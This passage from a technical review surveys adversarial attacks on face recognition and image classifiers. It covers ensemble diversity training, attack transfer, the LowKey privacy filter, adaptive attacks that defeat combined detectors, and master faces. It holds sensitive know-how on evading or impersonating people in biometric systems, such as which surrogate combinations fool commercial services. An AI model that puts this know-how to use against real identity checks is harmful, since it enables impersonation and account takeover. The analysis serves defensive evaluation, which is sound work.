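The evidence so far suggests that similar embeddings are only loosely linked to shared weaknesses, if at all. Attack transfer rates between public face models vary far more than the average loss from mapping one model's embeddings to another's would lead one to expect, although no one has mapped and attacked the same set of models. Li and Shao also found that the facial features that contribute most to the embedding are specific to each model. Similar embeddings are a reason to suspect shared weaknesses, but a defender still has to measure how often attacks transfer.

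### Three face models trained to differ

If separately trained models are too similar, a defender can try to train them to differ. Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues at NEC and Bar-Ilan University tried this in *Adversarial Robustness for Face Recognition* (2021), starting from adaptive diversity promotion (ADP), which Pang and colleagues had developed for classifiers.

ADP trains several classifiers together and leaves their confidence in the correct class alone. It makes them differ in how they spread the remaining probability over the wrong classes, so that a perturbation that pushes one classifier towards "frog" may push another towards "truck". For each classifier, the method removes the correct class from the list of probabilities and scales the rest to length 1. If these lists are the columns of a matrix P, the method subtracts the following from the training loss:

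α·H + β·log det(PᵀP)

H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across classes, and α and β are weights. For two classifiers, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their lists. It is 0 if their probabilities for the wrong classes are proportional and 1 if their lists are at right angles.

Amada and colleagues applied ADP to face models, but it did not make them noticeably harder to fool. They suspected this was because ADP diversifies class predictions, which the system discards after training, while attackers target embeddings. They therefore replaced the lists in P with the embeddings and dropped the entropy term. This version, called feature diversity promotion, also failed.

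Their explanation was that an embedding's direction has meaning only relative to the final-layer weights of the model that produced it. Those weights are the per-person directions from training, and each model learns its own set. In the two-dimensional example above, models A and B give Ana embeddings at right angles to each other, the greatest diversity the determinant can measure. Yet the models behave identically, so anything that makes A mistake Ana for Ben does the same to B. Rubab and colleagues' results without a map suggest that separately trained models already give the same face embeddings at nearly right angles, so penalizing similar directions would change little.

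The remedy was to have the three models share final-layer weights. Training then pulls all three embeddings of a person close to the same direction, while the penalty pushes them apart around it. The remaining differences in direction reflect how each model encodes the face.

Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2020) give more detail in *Improving Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition Systems*, an earlier version of the study written in Japanese. They trained three MobileFaceNets with the ArcFace loss on 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people and averaged the three embeddings of each face. The table shows accuracy on unaltered pairs. CFP-FP compares frontal photographs with profiles, and AgeDB-30 compares photographs taken many years apart. The row for adversarial training comes from the 2021 study.

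| Method | LFW | CFP-FP | AgeDB-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 99.30% | 89.60% | 94.22% |
| Three models, no diversity training | 99.12% | 89.71% | 94.15% |
| ADP | 98.90% | 86.20% | 90.52% |
| Feature diversity | 99.40% | 89.94% | 94.13% |
| Shared weights | 99.26% | 90.94% | 94.93% |
| Shared weights and ADP | 99.38% | 86.62% | 93.98% |
| Shared weights and feature diversity | 99.40% | 89.97% | 95.15% |
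| Adversarial training | 99.21% | 90.80% | 94.38% |

ADP lost more than three points of accuracy on both of the harder sets, although the 2021 study describes it as causing no loss. The full method, with shared weights and feature diversity, was at least as accurate as a single model on all three sets.

The researchers sampled 500 pairs of photographs of different people and attempted impersonation with full access to the models. In most tests they set no limit on the perturbation and recorded how large it had to be. Three ordinary models were about as easy to fool as one. Neither ADP nor feature diversity alone helped much, but sharing the weights did, and the full method required the largest perturbations. It was also the hardest to fool when the attacker built the images on a separate single model. The paper plots the results as curves and gives no summary figure for how much larger the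 perturbations had to be.

The diagnosis explains the failure of feature diversity better than the failure of ADP. Rotating a model's embeddings and final-layer weights together leaves its class predictions unchanged, so it does not affect ADP's measure. Sharing the weights did not make ADP work either. It seems more likely that ADP failed because attackers do not use the class predictions, as the researchers originally suspected.

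Amada and colleagues found their method more robust than adversarial training, but said their evaluation was less varied than those of other methods. They used one small backbone and one training set, and attacked the averaged embedding. A detector compares the models' separate decisions, which the study does not report for either the altered or the ordinary faces.

### Gradients and smoothness

A more general theory of transfer starts from the gradient. Suppose that an attacker changes an image by a total of ε in the direction of the surrogate's gradient. If θ is the angle between the two models' gradients and g is the second model's gradient, the second model's loss changes by roughly:

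ε ‖g‖ cos θ

When the gradients point the same way, the perturbation has its full effect on the second model. When they are 60 degrees apart it has half the effect, and at right angles almost none.

This holds only while the gradient stays nearly constant. A model is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two images, and the estimate above can then be off by up to βε²/2. If β is large, the gradients may be at right angles for the original image and line up a short distance away. *TRS* (2021), a study of classifiers, proves that gradient similarity and smoothness together limit transfer. For an attack aimed at a chosen class, its upper bound on the probability of transfer is:

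(e₁ + e₂) / (ℓ − εG(1 + √((1 + c)/2)) − βε²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered images, and ℓ is the smallest loss of either model for the attacker's chosen class on such an image. G caps the size of the gradients, and c is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients for any image. The bound applies only when ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

As a made-up example, if e₁ + e₂ = 0.2, ℓ = 5, εG = 1, βε² = 2 and the gradients are parallel, the bound is 20%. Making the gradients perpendicular lowers it to 15%. Making the models smoother instead, so that βε² is 0.5, lowers it to 8%. The relative sizes of these effects would change with other values, and no one is likely to know β for a large face model.

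The TRS training method adds two penalties to the usual loss. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between the models' gradients. Without the absolute value, training would favour opposite gradients and make the models' outputs contradict each other. The second is the size of the largest gradient found near each training image, which encourages smoothness.

### Training each model on the others' weaknesses

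DVERGE, a method by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, searches for the non-robust features directly. Given a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck, it alters the cat picture slightly until one of the first network's inner layers responds as it does to the truck. A person still sees a cat, so the alteration consists of patterns that only the network associates with trucks. The method then trains the other networks to classify the altered picture as a cat, and the networks take turns in each role.

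The training objective for network i is to minimise the sum, over every other network j, of

lossᵢ(x′ⱼ, y)

where x′ⱼ is the picture altered to mislead network j and y is its true class. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) shows that the original objective also included the loss on unaltered pictures, which DVERGE drops in practice. Because each network has to resist only the other networks' weaknesses, it can keep some non-robust features of its own. That costs less accuracy than adversarial training, in which a network has to resist its own weaknesses as well.

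Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured transfer among three small ResNets on CIFAR-10, with image changes limited to about 8 brightness steps. Under ADP, 60% to 70% of the images that fooled one network also fooled another. Under GAL, an older method that only separates the gradients, the rate was above 80% between two of the networks. Under DVERGE, it was 3% to 6%.

*TRS* later retested these methods on CIFAR-10 against a PGD attacker with full access to all the networks. The table gives the share of altered images that the networks together still classified correctly. The limits on pixel changes are converted to brightness steps.

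| Training method | Limit of 2.6 steps | Limit of 5.1 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| TRS, gradient penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The gradient penalty was useless without the smoothness penalty, as the theory predicts. ADP offered almost no protection at the larger limit, so its failure on faces may have had little to do with the type of image. TRS did best here but not in every test. Against single-step FGSM with a limit of 5.1 steps per pixel, it classified 44.2% of the images correctly, compared with 63.8% for DVERGE and 58.8% for ADP. Even the best method failed on most of the images once PGD could change each pixel by up to 5 steps.

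### What diversity training would offer a detector

All these methods aim to keep the combined answer correct under attack, which is harder than getting one model to disagree. The miss-rate bounds for three models imply that an attack built on one DVERGE network would fool both of the others at most 6% of the time, compared with between 20% and 70% for ADP. If the attacker builds the image on only one of the models, DVERGE's low transfer rates therefore make it more useful to a detector than its modest accuracy against an attacker with full access suggests.

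Smoothness helps in a different way, by making the models resist a perturbation. If they all resist it, they all give the right answer and there is no disagreement to detect. Counting only alarms would therefore underrate the method, so a test should count the attacks that succeed unnoticed.

Applying TRS or DVERGE to faces would require a new training objective, because a face system compares embeddings instead of choosing a class. TRS's gradient penalty could use the gradient of the similarity score with respect to the pixels. Rotating a model's embeddings does not change that gradient, so the models could not satisfy the penalty just by using different coordinates, as they could with feature diversity. DVERGE also works through the pixels, so it should have the same advantage.

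The defender would have to train the models together, which rules out combining commercial systems from different suppliers. The effect on false alarms is also uncertain. Bagnall and colleagues trained their networks to disagree on noisy images, and the networks often raised false alarms on such images. DVERGE may avoid that problem because it trains every network to give the correct answer on altered images. Testing this would require recording each model's decisions on poor-quality but unaltered photographs, because the averaged answer can stay accurate while the models disagree.

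## Attacks built against several models at once

Most of the transfer rates given so far are for images built using one model. An attacker who expects several models can instead look for one image that fools them all. If this works, the models agree on the wrong answer, so a disagreement detector doesn't flag the image.

An attacker who targets several models at once may have copies of the detector's own models, or may build the image on several surrogate models and hope that it also works on the detector's. Most evidence on surrogates comes from face models, while most evidence on attackers with full knowledge comes from classifiers of small images.

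### How much harder several models are to fool than one

In the three-model example, the miss rate depended on b and c, the shares of images fooling A that also fool B and C. These shares measure how alike the models are if the attacker builds the images against A alone. But an attacker who builds them against all three models is searching for images that also fool B and C, which pushes b and c towards 1. The attacker's remaining obstacle is the limit on the perturbation.

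The gradient gives a rough idea of the extra cost. Suppose that k models all need the same change in score, that their gradients have the same size, and that the cosine between any two gradients is c. The smallest perturbation that fools all of them is larger than the one that fools a single model by a factor of:

√(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

| Cosine between gradients | 3 models | 10 models | Any number of models |
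|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.16 | no ceiling |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.75 | at most 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.35 | at most 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.05 | at most 1.05 |

Fooling three models with unrelated gradients requires a perturbation 73% larger than fooling one. If the cosine between the models' gradients is 0.5, the increase can't exceed 41%, however many models are added. The formula measures the combined size of all the pixel changes and treats the models as linear, so the actual increase will differ. Still, attackers can often use a larger perturbation, because fooling a face model directly takes a much smaller change than the transfer tests allowed.

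The finer measures of disagreement don't obviously help. If every model embeds an impersonation image close to the target's own photograph, the scores are all high and the embeddings are as consistent across models as they would be for a real picture of the target. An attacker trying to evade recognition can get much the same consistency by making every model embed the image close to the same other person.

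### LowKey and two commercial systems

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) is a privacy filter for photographs that people post online. It uses four surrogate models to alter each photograph, combining two 152-layer backbones, IR-152 and ResNet-152, with the ArcFace and CosFace losses. The researchers trained all four on the same collection of celebrity photographs, so the set is less varied than one might expect of four models.

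They tested the filter on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 celebrities. They altered all the stored photographs of 100 of these people and then searched with new, unaltered ones. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person. Fawkes is an earlier privacy filter.

| System and results counted | Unaltered photographs | Altered with Fawkes | Altered with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
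| Amazon, first result | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, first 50 results | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first result | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Neither company had published its model, and LowKey uses no output from the system it is meant to fool. The often-quoted figure of "below 1%" counts only the first result. Police commonly review a longer list, and Amazon's first 50 results included the right person in 2.4% of searches.

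The researchers also compared attacks built against all four surrogates at once with attacks built against each one alone. The next table shows how often each of four smaller models, none of them surrogates, still listed the right person among the first 50 results. The last column gives a bound, of the same kind as before, on how often at least one of the four would have done so.

| Surrogate | IR-50, ArcFace | IR-50, CosFace | ResNet-50, ArcFace | ResNet-50, CosFace | At least one of the four |
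|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-152, ArcFace | 9.9% | 18.3% | 41.6% | 46.2% | 46.2–100% |
| IR-152, CosFace | 2.8% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 13.9–30.2% |
| ResNet-152, ArcFace | 16.8% | 22.0% | 5.2% | 8.8% | 22.0–52.8% |
| ResNet-152, CosFace | 14.8% | 19.2% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 19.2–47.6% |
| All four together | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 4.2–12.7% |

Against any one model, using all four surrogates worked barely better than using the best single surrogate for that model, and against the two IR-50 models it worked slightly worse. But it worked more consistently across models. With any one surrogate, at least one model still recognised the person in 13.9% of searches or more, which would have revealed the attack. With all four, the most resistant model recognised the person in only 4.2%. The smaller models share their training photographs, losses and backbone families with the surrogates, so a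 more varied detector should do better.

LowKey has weaknesses that matter for a live system. It changes skin texture and adds spots, and the researchers concede that the changes are noticeable. With a fainter version, Amazon's 50 results included the right person in 17.2% of searches. In a smaller test on full-size photographs of ten people, Amazon's first result was correct in 11.0% of searches and Microsoft's in none. A defender running both would therefore have seen a conflict in about one search in nine.

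Li and Shao also found that every face attack they tested worked better when they built it on three models instead of one. Parlayıcı and colleagues built evasion images on three models and tested them on a fourth, allowing changes of up to 16 brightness steps. A momentum attack succeeded 54.8% of the time when the fourth model received the whole photograph shrunk to size, as in most papers on privacy filters, but only 24.4% of the time when the model received an aligned crop, as in a real system. The rate rose to 74.6% when the researchers accounted for alignment while building the images. A defender who tests only with images built without accounting for alignment could therefore credit the detector with protection that comes from resampling during alignment.

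### What a later model can add

Photographs altered by LowKey have to work even against models developed after the photographs are posted. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this puts privacy filters at a disadvantage, because a company that has collected an altered photograph can keep trying new models on it, while the owner can no longer change the perturbation.

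The researchers tested the filters against models released at different times. The April 2021 version of Fawkes fooled several older models but failed against MagFace, a face model published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace as well as the older models, but largely failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. CLIP is a general image model from OpenAI, released in the same month as LowKey. The adapted version misidentified about 8% of ordinary photographs and only 16% of those altered with LowKey.

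The original CLIP recognised 83% of ordinary faces and had an error rate of 29% under LowKey. Further training on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to the attack. The researchers restored the resistance by blending the weights of the two versions, which lowered accuracy to 92%. CLIP's unusual architecture and original training data evidently did not protect it on their own. Perhaps training on faces teaches a model the same fragile features that other face models use, in which case the most useful model to add to a detector may be one that is slightly worse at recognising faces.

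They also found that attacks on ordinary photographs worked less well against newer models. They used four classifiers from 2015 or earlier to make the altered images, changing pixel values by at most 16 brightness steps. A ResNet-101 from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered images correctly, compared with 76% of the originals. A vision transformer from October 2020 classified 57% of the altered images correctly, compared with 83% of the originals.

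Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also combined MagFace with a more resistant model. MagFace's first guess was right for 96.6% of ordinary photographs, and adding its second guess raised that only to 96.8%. Adding the other model's first guess instead gave a much larger gain, which suggests that the two models make quite different mistakes. A second version of the system used the resistant model only when MagFace found no close match, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs. This worked because both filters push a photograph away from every face, so MagFace finds no close match. An impersonation attack would give MagFace a close match to the wrong person, so the system would never use the other model.

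Adding a new model to a disagreement detector helps more with stored photographs than with live images, because the attacker has to submit a stored photograph before the operator adds the model. An operator who has kept the enrolment pictures can run each new model over them and look for conflicts with the older models' results, and an attacker who enrolled with an altered picture years ago cannot respond. With live images, the attacker can wait until the new model is in use and then build images against it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make the same distinction and say that attacks with live images favour the attacker. They also expect that someone could build images that fool CLIP and the older models together. A new model would then protect a live system only until attackers had a copy of it or a close enough surrogate.

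### Three combined defences and an attacker who knows them

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified. Whether an attack was adaptive became important in 2017, when *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* showed that attackers could get past ten published detection methods. In the same year, He, Wei and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defences might be strong together. They gave the attacker full knowledge of three combined defences, each related to a disagreement detector.

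Feature squeezing runs one classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It flags the image if the class probabilities differ too much between any two versions. Its inventors reported 99.74% accuracy at separating clean images from altered ones when the attacker did not know about the defence.

The specialists+1 ensemble is closer to a detector with several models. A generalist network chooses among all ten classes, and twenty specialists each choose among some of them. If the generalist and every specialist that covers its chosen class agree, the system averages their answers. Otherwise it averages the answers of all the networks, which lowers its confidence. The system can then reject images with low confidence. Its inventors had reported that altered images produced low confidence.

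The third defence combined three detectors from separate papers and flagged an image if any of them did. Two are small networks trained to recognise altered images, and the other checks whether the features in the classifier's last hidden layer look normal.

The attacker succeeded on every test image against feature squeezing and the specialists. Warren He and colleagues don't state a success rate for the three detectors, but they built images that passed all of them. The table gives the average distortion, which is the combined size of all the pixel changes on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

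| Combined defence | Images | Compared with | Distortion for the comparison | Distortion for the combination | Extra distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | fewer colours only | 3.86 | 4.76 | 23% |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | fewer colours only | 0.945 | 0.601 | −36% |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | one ordinary network | 3.65 | 3.87 | 6% |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | no detector | 0.11 | 0.18 | 60% |

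The negative figure is probably due to an imperfect search rather than to the defence. An image that passes the combined check should nearly always fool the version with fewer colours too, so a better search against that version alone would have found distortions of 0.601 or less.

They explain that little extra distortion was needed because images built to pass one defence often pass the others as well. Images built only against the first of the three detectors passed the second 43% of the time and the third 96% of the time, so at least 39% must have passed all three. The components also differed in strength. Smoothing alone did not raise the distortion needed on CIFAR-10 (0.205, compared with 0.214 for an undefended network), so an attacker who had overcome the colour reduction needed little more distortion to overcome smoothing as well.

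The specialists show the effect most clearly. Ten specialists cover any given class, so the attacker had to make eleven networks agree. The attack succeeded, and the networks' average confidence was higher than on clean images. If their gradients were unrelated, fooling eleven networks would take 3.3 times the distortion needed to fool one. The measured factor was 1.06, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88 in the formula above. Networks that learn the same digits with the same architecture are probably more alike than face models from different suppliers, so this is close to a worst case for the defender.

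One result on feature squeezing casts doubt on using a cut-off for disagreement to detect attacks. On CIFAR-10, successful attacks had a lower average disagreement score (0.168) than the original images (0.225), so by this measure the altered images appeared more normal than the originals.

The conclusion that fooling a combination takes little more distortion than fooling its strongest part needs some qualification. For the three detectors, He and colleagues give only a comparison with an undefended network. Feature squeezing roughly tripled the distortion needed on both datasets, compared with no defence. They call the changes small, which is fair for CIFAR-10, where a distortion of 0.601 spread evenly is under three brightness steps per value. On MNIST, a distortion of 4.76 spread evenly is about 43 steps per pixel, which a person would notice.

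### Later ensembles that did not hold up

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tried to attack it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, although nearly all had already faced some adaptive attack. They used only known techniques, and their attacks were usually simpler than the original ones. Three of the thirteen defences are ensembles, all tested on CIFAR-10.

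| Defence | How the networks differ | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the retest | Limit in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | each sorts the classes into two different groups | 57% | 5% | 8 steps |
| Adaptive diversity promotion | training spreads their wrong answers | 48% | 0% | 2.6 steps |
| EMPIR | each stores its numbers with different precision | 13.5%, at a limit of 25.5 steps | 1.5% | 8 steps |

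The original tests of adaptive diversity promotion, the method that also failed to protect face models, used several attacks, but these were similar to one another and probably stopped too soon. Running one of them more thoroughly lowered the accuracy from 48% to 7%, and a newer attack lowered it to zero. The original papers on the other two ensembles did not include an adaptive attack.

These systems vote or average, so they can give a wrong answer while some of their networks are still right. A disagreement detector would have flagged some of those images, but the retest does not show how many. The retest also covers two detectors that compare a network's behaviour on an image with its behaviour on noisy copies. Accuracy fell to 1% or less in both cases. Against one of them, the attacker tried to make the network's outputs match those of a genuine image from another class. An attacker impersonating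 a face already has this aim, because they want an embedding like that of the target's real photograph.

Ensembles can still help somewhat against adaptive attacks. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, redesigned the error-correcting approach and found it more robust than an ordinary ensemble, though they agreed that most ensembles remain vulnerable.

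### Why a very good detector would be surprising

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect an altered image than to classify it correctly. Suppose a detector handles every change up to a distance ε, meaning that it does not reject the original image and either rejects the altered one or labels it correctly. Then one can build a classifier that cannot reject images but handles every change up to ε/2.

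The new classifier runs the detector on the altered image and, if the detector accepts it, uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one for any that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that image. At least one exists, because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Every image searched is also within ε of the original, since the two distances add up to at most ε, so any label the detector gives there must be right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

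This result can be used to check published claims quickly. The share of images on which a detector fails is at most the sum of its false alarm rate, miss rate and ordinary error rate. Suppose a team reports a detector of adversarial faces with 1% false alarms, 5% missed attacks and 1% ordinary errors for any change of up to 8 brightness steps. That would imply a system that is right on at least 93% of images after any change of up to 4 steps. At that 4-step limit, the momentum attack in Li and Shao's tests evaded MobileFace 99.2% of the time. The team would therefore have either made a very large advance or used attacks that were too weak.

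Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors of adversarial inputs, which covered ordinary images and digits. The results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best then known. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a perturbation distance where the best classifier had 30%. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

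The theorem does not rule out a useful disagreement detector. The search it requires is far too slow to run, so the argument rests on the assumption that giving classifiers unlimited computing time when they are used would not make them much more robust. Tramèr gives evidence for that assumption but no proof. The theorem also needs a proper measure of distance, so it does not cover attacks with a visible patch, such as printed glasses. Where it does apply, it still allows detection to cover changes twice as large as classification can. It concerns detectors that withstand every possible change within the limit, so it is compatible with a detector that stops most of the attacks people actually send because those people lack the right models or the skill.

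### More models, secret models and fewer attempts

One reply to He and colleagues is that they combined too few defences. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) built *ATHENA*, an ensemble of many weak defences that each use a different transformation of the image. They report that the error rate falls as the number and variety of defences grow. The formula for several models suggests that variety matters more than number. If the cosine between the models' gradients is 0.5, an attacker needs a perturbation 1.22 times as large for three models as for one, and 1.35 times as large for ten. Three models with unrelated gradients already raise this to 1.73. Adding models also leads to more disagreements about honest users.

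Another defense is to keep the models secret. This rules out the attacks that He and colleagues used, which require access to the models. But LowKey worked against Amazon's and Microsoft's models, which were also secret. Secrecy seems most useful when a model differs greatly from any surrogate an attacker could use, as CLIP differed from LowKey's surrogates. It would probably offer little protection for a model with a common design that was trained on a public dataset.

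An operator could also rotate the models, for example by drawing three at random from a pool of ten for each attempt. If an image fools seven of the ten, it has a 29% chance of fooling all three models in a draw. A fixed set of three chosen at random would carry the same 29% risk, but repeating the attempt with the same image wouldn't increase it. With rotation, five attempts raise the chance of getting through at least once to 82%, so the operator must strictly limit attempts. Rotation also requires ten stored embeddings per person, and it doesn't stop an attacker who knows the whole pool and builds the image against all ten models.

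Limiting attempts has a clearer benefit, because it makes it hard to attack a system by learning from its answers. Not telling the user which model rejected the image would also help. Neither measure affects an image that an attacker has finished building on surrogate models before the first attempt.

### A defence that limits the influence of any one member

An attacker can sway an ensemble's average by fooling one network very strongly. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), the most prominent recent attempt to make an ensemble robust, addresses this by ranking the members' adjusted scores for each class and using the median, or another fixed place in the ranking, so that one extreme score has little effect. With ten separately trained networks and attacks limited to 6 brightness steps, this gave 17 times the accuracy of ordinary averaging on CIFAR-10. Requiring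 every model to accept a face has the same advantage, because a high score from one model can't offset a rejection by another.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's main system needs only one network. It takes several noisy, reduced copies of the image and combines the answers that different layers would give. They had noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the inner layers still mostly indicate a dog. They reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under a standard set of attacks with a limit of 8 steps.

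A first retest in November 2024 put the accuracy near zero, but it contained a mistake. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the changes to the images had accumulated from one round of the attack to the next, reaching up to 20 times the limit. The corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges the error and thanks Fort for finding it. With the limit enforced, the attack lowered the released system's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

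Fort reported a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defence. Nobody has published a test of that version with the corrected attack, so the two results do not conflict. Most of the original robustness came from the random noise and the ranking, which hid the gradient from standard attacks. A disagreement detector that chooses its models at random or uses a hard cut-off could look strong in a standard test for the same reason.

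### Adaptive tests on faces

A brief search found no adaptive tests of face-model ensembles from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *StyleAT* (2026), which trains face recognition to withstand changes such as make-up or a different pose. It mainly considers attackers who know both the model and the defence, and measures how many genuine pairs the system still accepts. It does not compare the outputs of several models.

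The best direct evidence on faces is still the 2021 study by Amada and colleagues, in which an attacker with full access fooled three ordinary face models about as easily as one. That attack had to move only the average embedding, and making all three models agree should require a somewhat larger perturbation. To test a disagreement detector, researchers would give the attacker every model and cut-off, and measure how large the perturbation must be as the defender adds models. If each added model increased the required perturbation as little as it did for He and colleagues' specialists, the extra false alarms would soon outweigh the protection.

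## Faces that every model misreads in the same way

An attacker usually fits a perturbation to particular models, so a model outside that set may expose it. Other false inputs rely on what face models have in common. Models tend to give the same pairs of people high similarity scores, and they arrange ordinary faces in similar ways. If all the models accept an image for one of these reasons, their agreement is not evidence that the right person is in front of the camera. Master faces, reconstructed faces, look-alikes and morphed photographs raise this problem, though to very different degrees.

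### Master faces

A master face is a face that matches the stored photographs of many people. An attacker can try it on an account without knowing what the owner looks like. Such faces exist because embeddings are not spread evenly, and in a crowded region one point can lie within the match threshold of many people's embeddings.

The technical report *Pairwise Accuracy Is Not Security* (Nazari, 2026) gives a recent example. It describes a CosFace model that judged 99.65% of LFW's standard pairs correctly, yet nine points in the model's embedding space matched 47.2% of the 5,749 people in the set. An embedding can't be shown to a camera, but Nazari also altered ordinary photographs so that the model embedded them near the nine points, and those images matched 45.7% of the people.

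The 47.2% figure overstates the risk to a real system, mainly because Nazari optimised the points on the same photographs used to count the matches. To do the same, an attacker would already need everyone's photograph. The result also depended heavily on how the software cropped the faces. With a different face detector, the same model was almost as accurate (99.58%), but nine points matched only 0.23% of people. The reason is not clear from Nazari's experiments.

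The thresholds were also coarse. Nazari aimed for a false accept rate of 0.1%, but each of LFW's ten test folds has only 300 different-person pairs, so the lowest rate above zero is one in 300, or about 0.33%. With the second face detector, rounding up to that rate instead of down to zero raised the share of people matched from 0.23% to 24.6%.

Nazari attacked six models one at a time and did not test the resulting images on a second model. Each image is a photograph perturbed to fit a single model, so another model would probably reject many of these images.

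### Master faces tested on several models

Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (*Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, 2021) tested master faces on models they had not used to build them. They generated one face with an Inception-ResNet trained on CASIA-WebFace, and another with both that network and DR-GAN, which has a different architecture but overlapping training photographs. The table shows how much of an LFW test set each face matched. Its first column of figures gives each model's ordinary false accept rate, which was high for some models.

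| Model judging the face | Ordinary strangers | Face built on one model | Face built on two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet, CASIA-WebFace | 3.3% | 34.7% | 29.7% |
| DR-GAN | 3.7% | 8.1% | 27.8% |
| ArcFace | 12.3% | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| Inception-ResNet, MS-Celeb | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| FaceNet | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The second face worked well on both models used to build it. The paper does not report the share of people it matched on both at once, which could be anything up to 27.8%. The face also matched more people than an ordinary stranger's face would on ArcFace, but almost nobody on FaceNet. A detector that ran the first Inception-ResNet alongside FaceNet would have found a disagreement in at least 98% of the cases where the Inception-ResNet accepted the face.

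*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum et al., 2022) tested master faces published by two groups on six newer models. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the faces matched an average of at most 0.31% of people, although one of the groups had reported 17% to 22% on the models it attacked. An old model and a new one would therefore have disagreed about most of the accounts these faces could open on the old model. But the new model alone would have rejected most of those attempts, so checking for disagreement would have added little.

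### The ordinary impostor as a yardstick

A master face is only worth building if it works better than the random strangers' faces an ordinary impostor would submit. If the false accept rate is F, each of the impostor's tries succeeds with probability F, so the chance of success in Q tries is at most Q × F. With five tries and a false accept rate of one in 10,000, that chance is at most 0.05%.

Paik, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, consider an attacker who has only a few tries, learns only whether each one succeeded, and knows neither the system's internals nor the enrolled person's face. They conclude from earlier studies that, under these conditions, master faces had done no better than an ordinary impostor against modern systems.

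The ceiling is only rough, because F is an average over many faces and some faces match more strangers than others. Paik and colleagues exploited this in an attack that assumes the attacker can pay for the same commercial face-comparison service that the target system uses, and so learn how the service arranges faces. In their main tests, with 5 to 30 tries and false accept rates of one in 10,000 or lower, their master faces succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as random faces.

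The absolute rates stayed low. On Amazon's service, five master faces matched 0.143% of LFW photographs at a false accept rate of one in 10,000, compared with 0.049% for five random faces. The difference matters more when a system searches a gallery. If 1,000 people are enrolled and their chances of matching are independent, these rates imply a 76% chance that the master faces match at least one person, compared with 39% for the random faces.

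Paik and colleagues also built master faces on one ArcFace model and tested them on four other systems. The table shows the share of LFW photographs matched by at least one of 30 master faces, again at a false accept rate of one in 10,000.

| System judging the faces | Random faces | Built on the ArcFace model | Built for this system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, ResNet-100 | 0.33% | 1.18% | 1.69% |
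| A second ArcFace, IResNet-101 | 0.29% | 1.42% | 1.51% |
| AdaFace, vision transformer | 0.27% | 1.08% | 0.90% |
| Amazon | 0.29% | 0.47% | 0.82% |

The transferred faces did better than random faces on every system, so the crowded regions of different models must overlap somewhat. On the vision transformer, the transferred faces did slightly better than faces built for that model.

Disagreement between models would still expose many attempts to use master faces. The faces matched 2.07% of the photographs on the ArcFace model used to build them. Paik and colleagues do not say which photographs each system matched, but their totals are enough to calculate a minimum rate of disagreement. If a detector ran the ArcFace model alongside the vision transformer, the two would disagree on at least 48% of the accounts that the ArcFace model alone would have opened. With Amazon's service as the second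 model, the minimum is 77%.

### Reconstructed faces

A reconstructed face is an image generated to match a particular person's identity. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) generated such faces in *Breaking High Confidence*, assuming an attacker who never sees the target's photograph but can obtain 100 confidence scores comparing other faces with it. The attack therefore needs a system that reveals its scores, or an insider who can read them.

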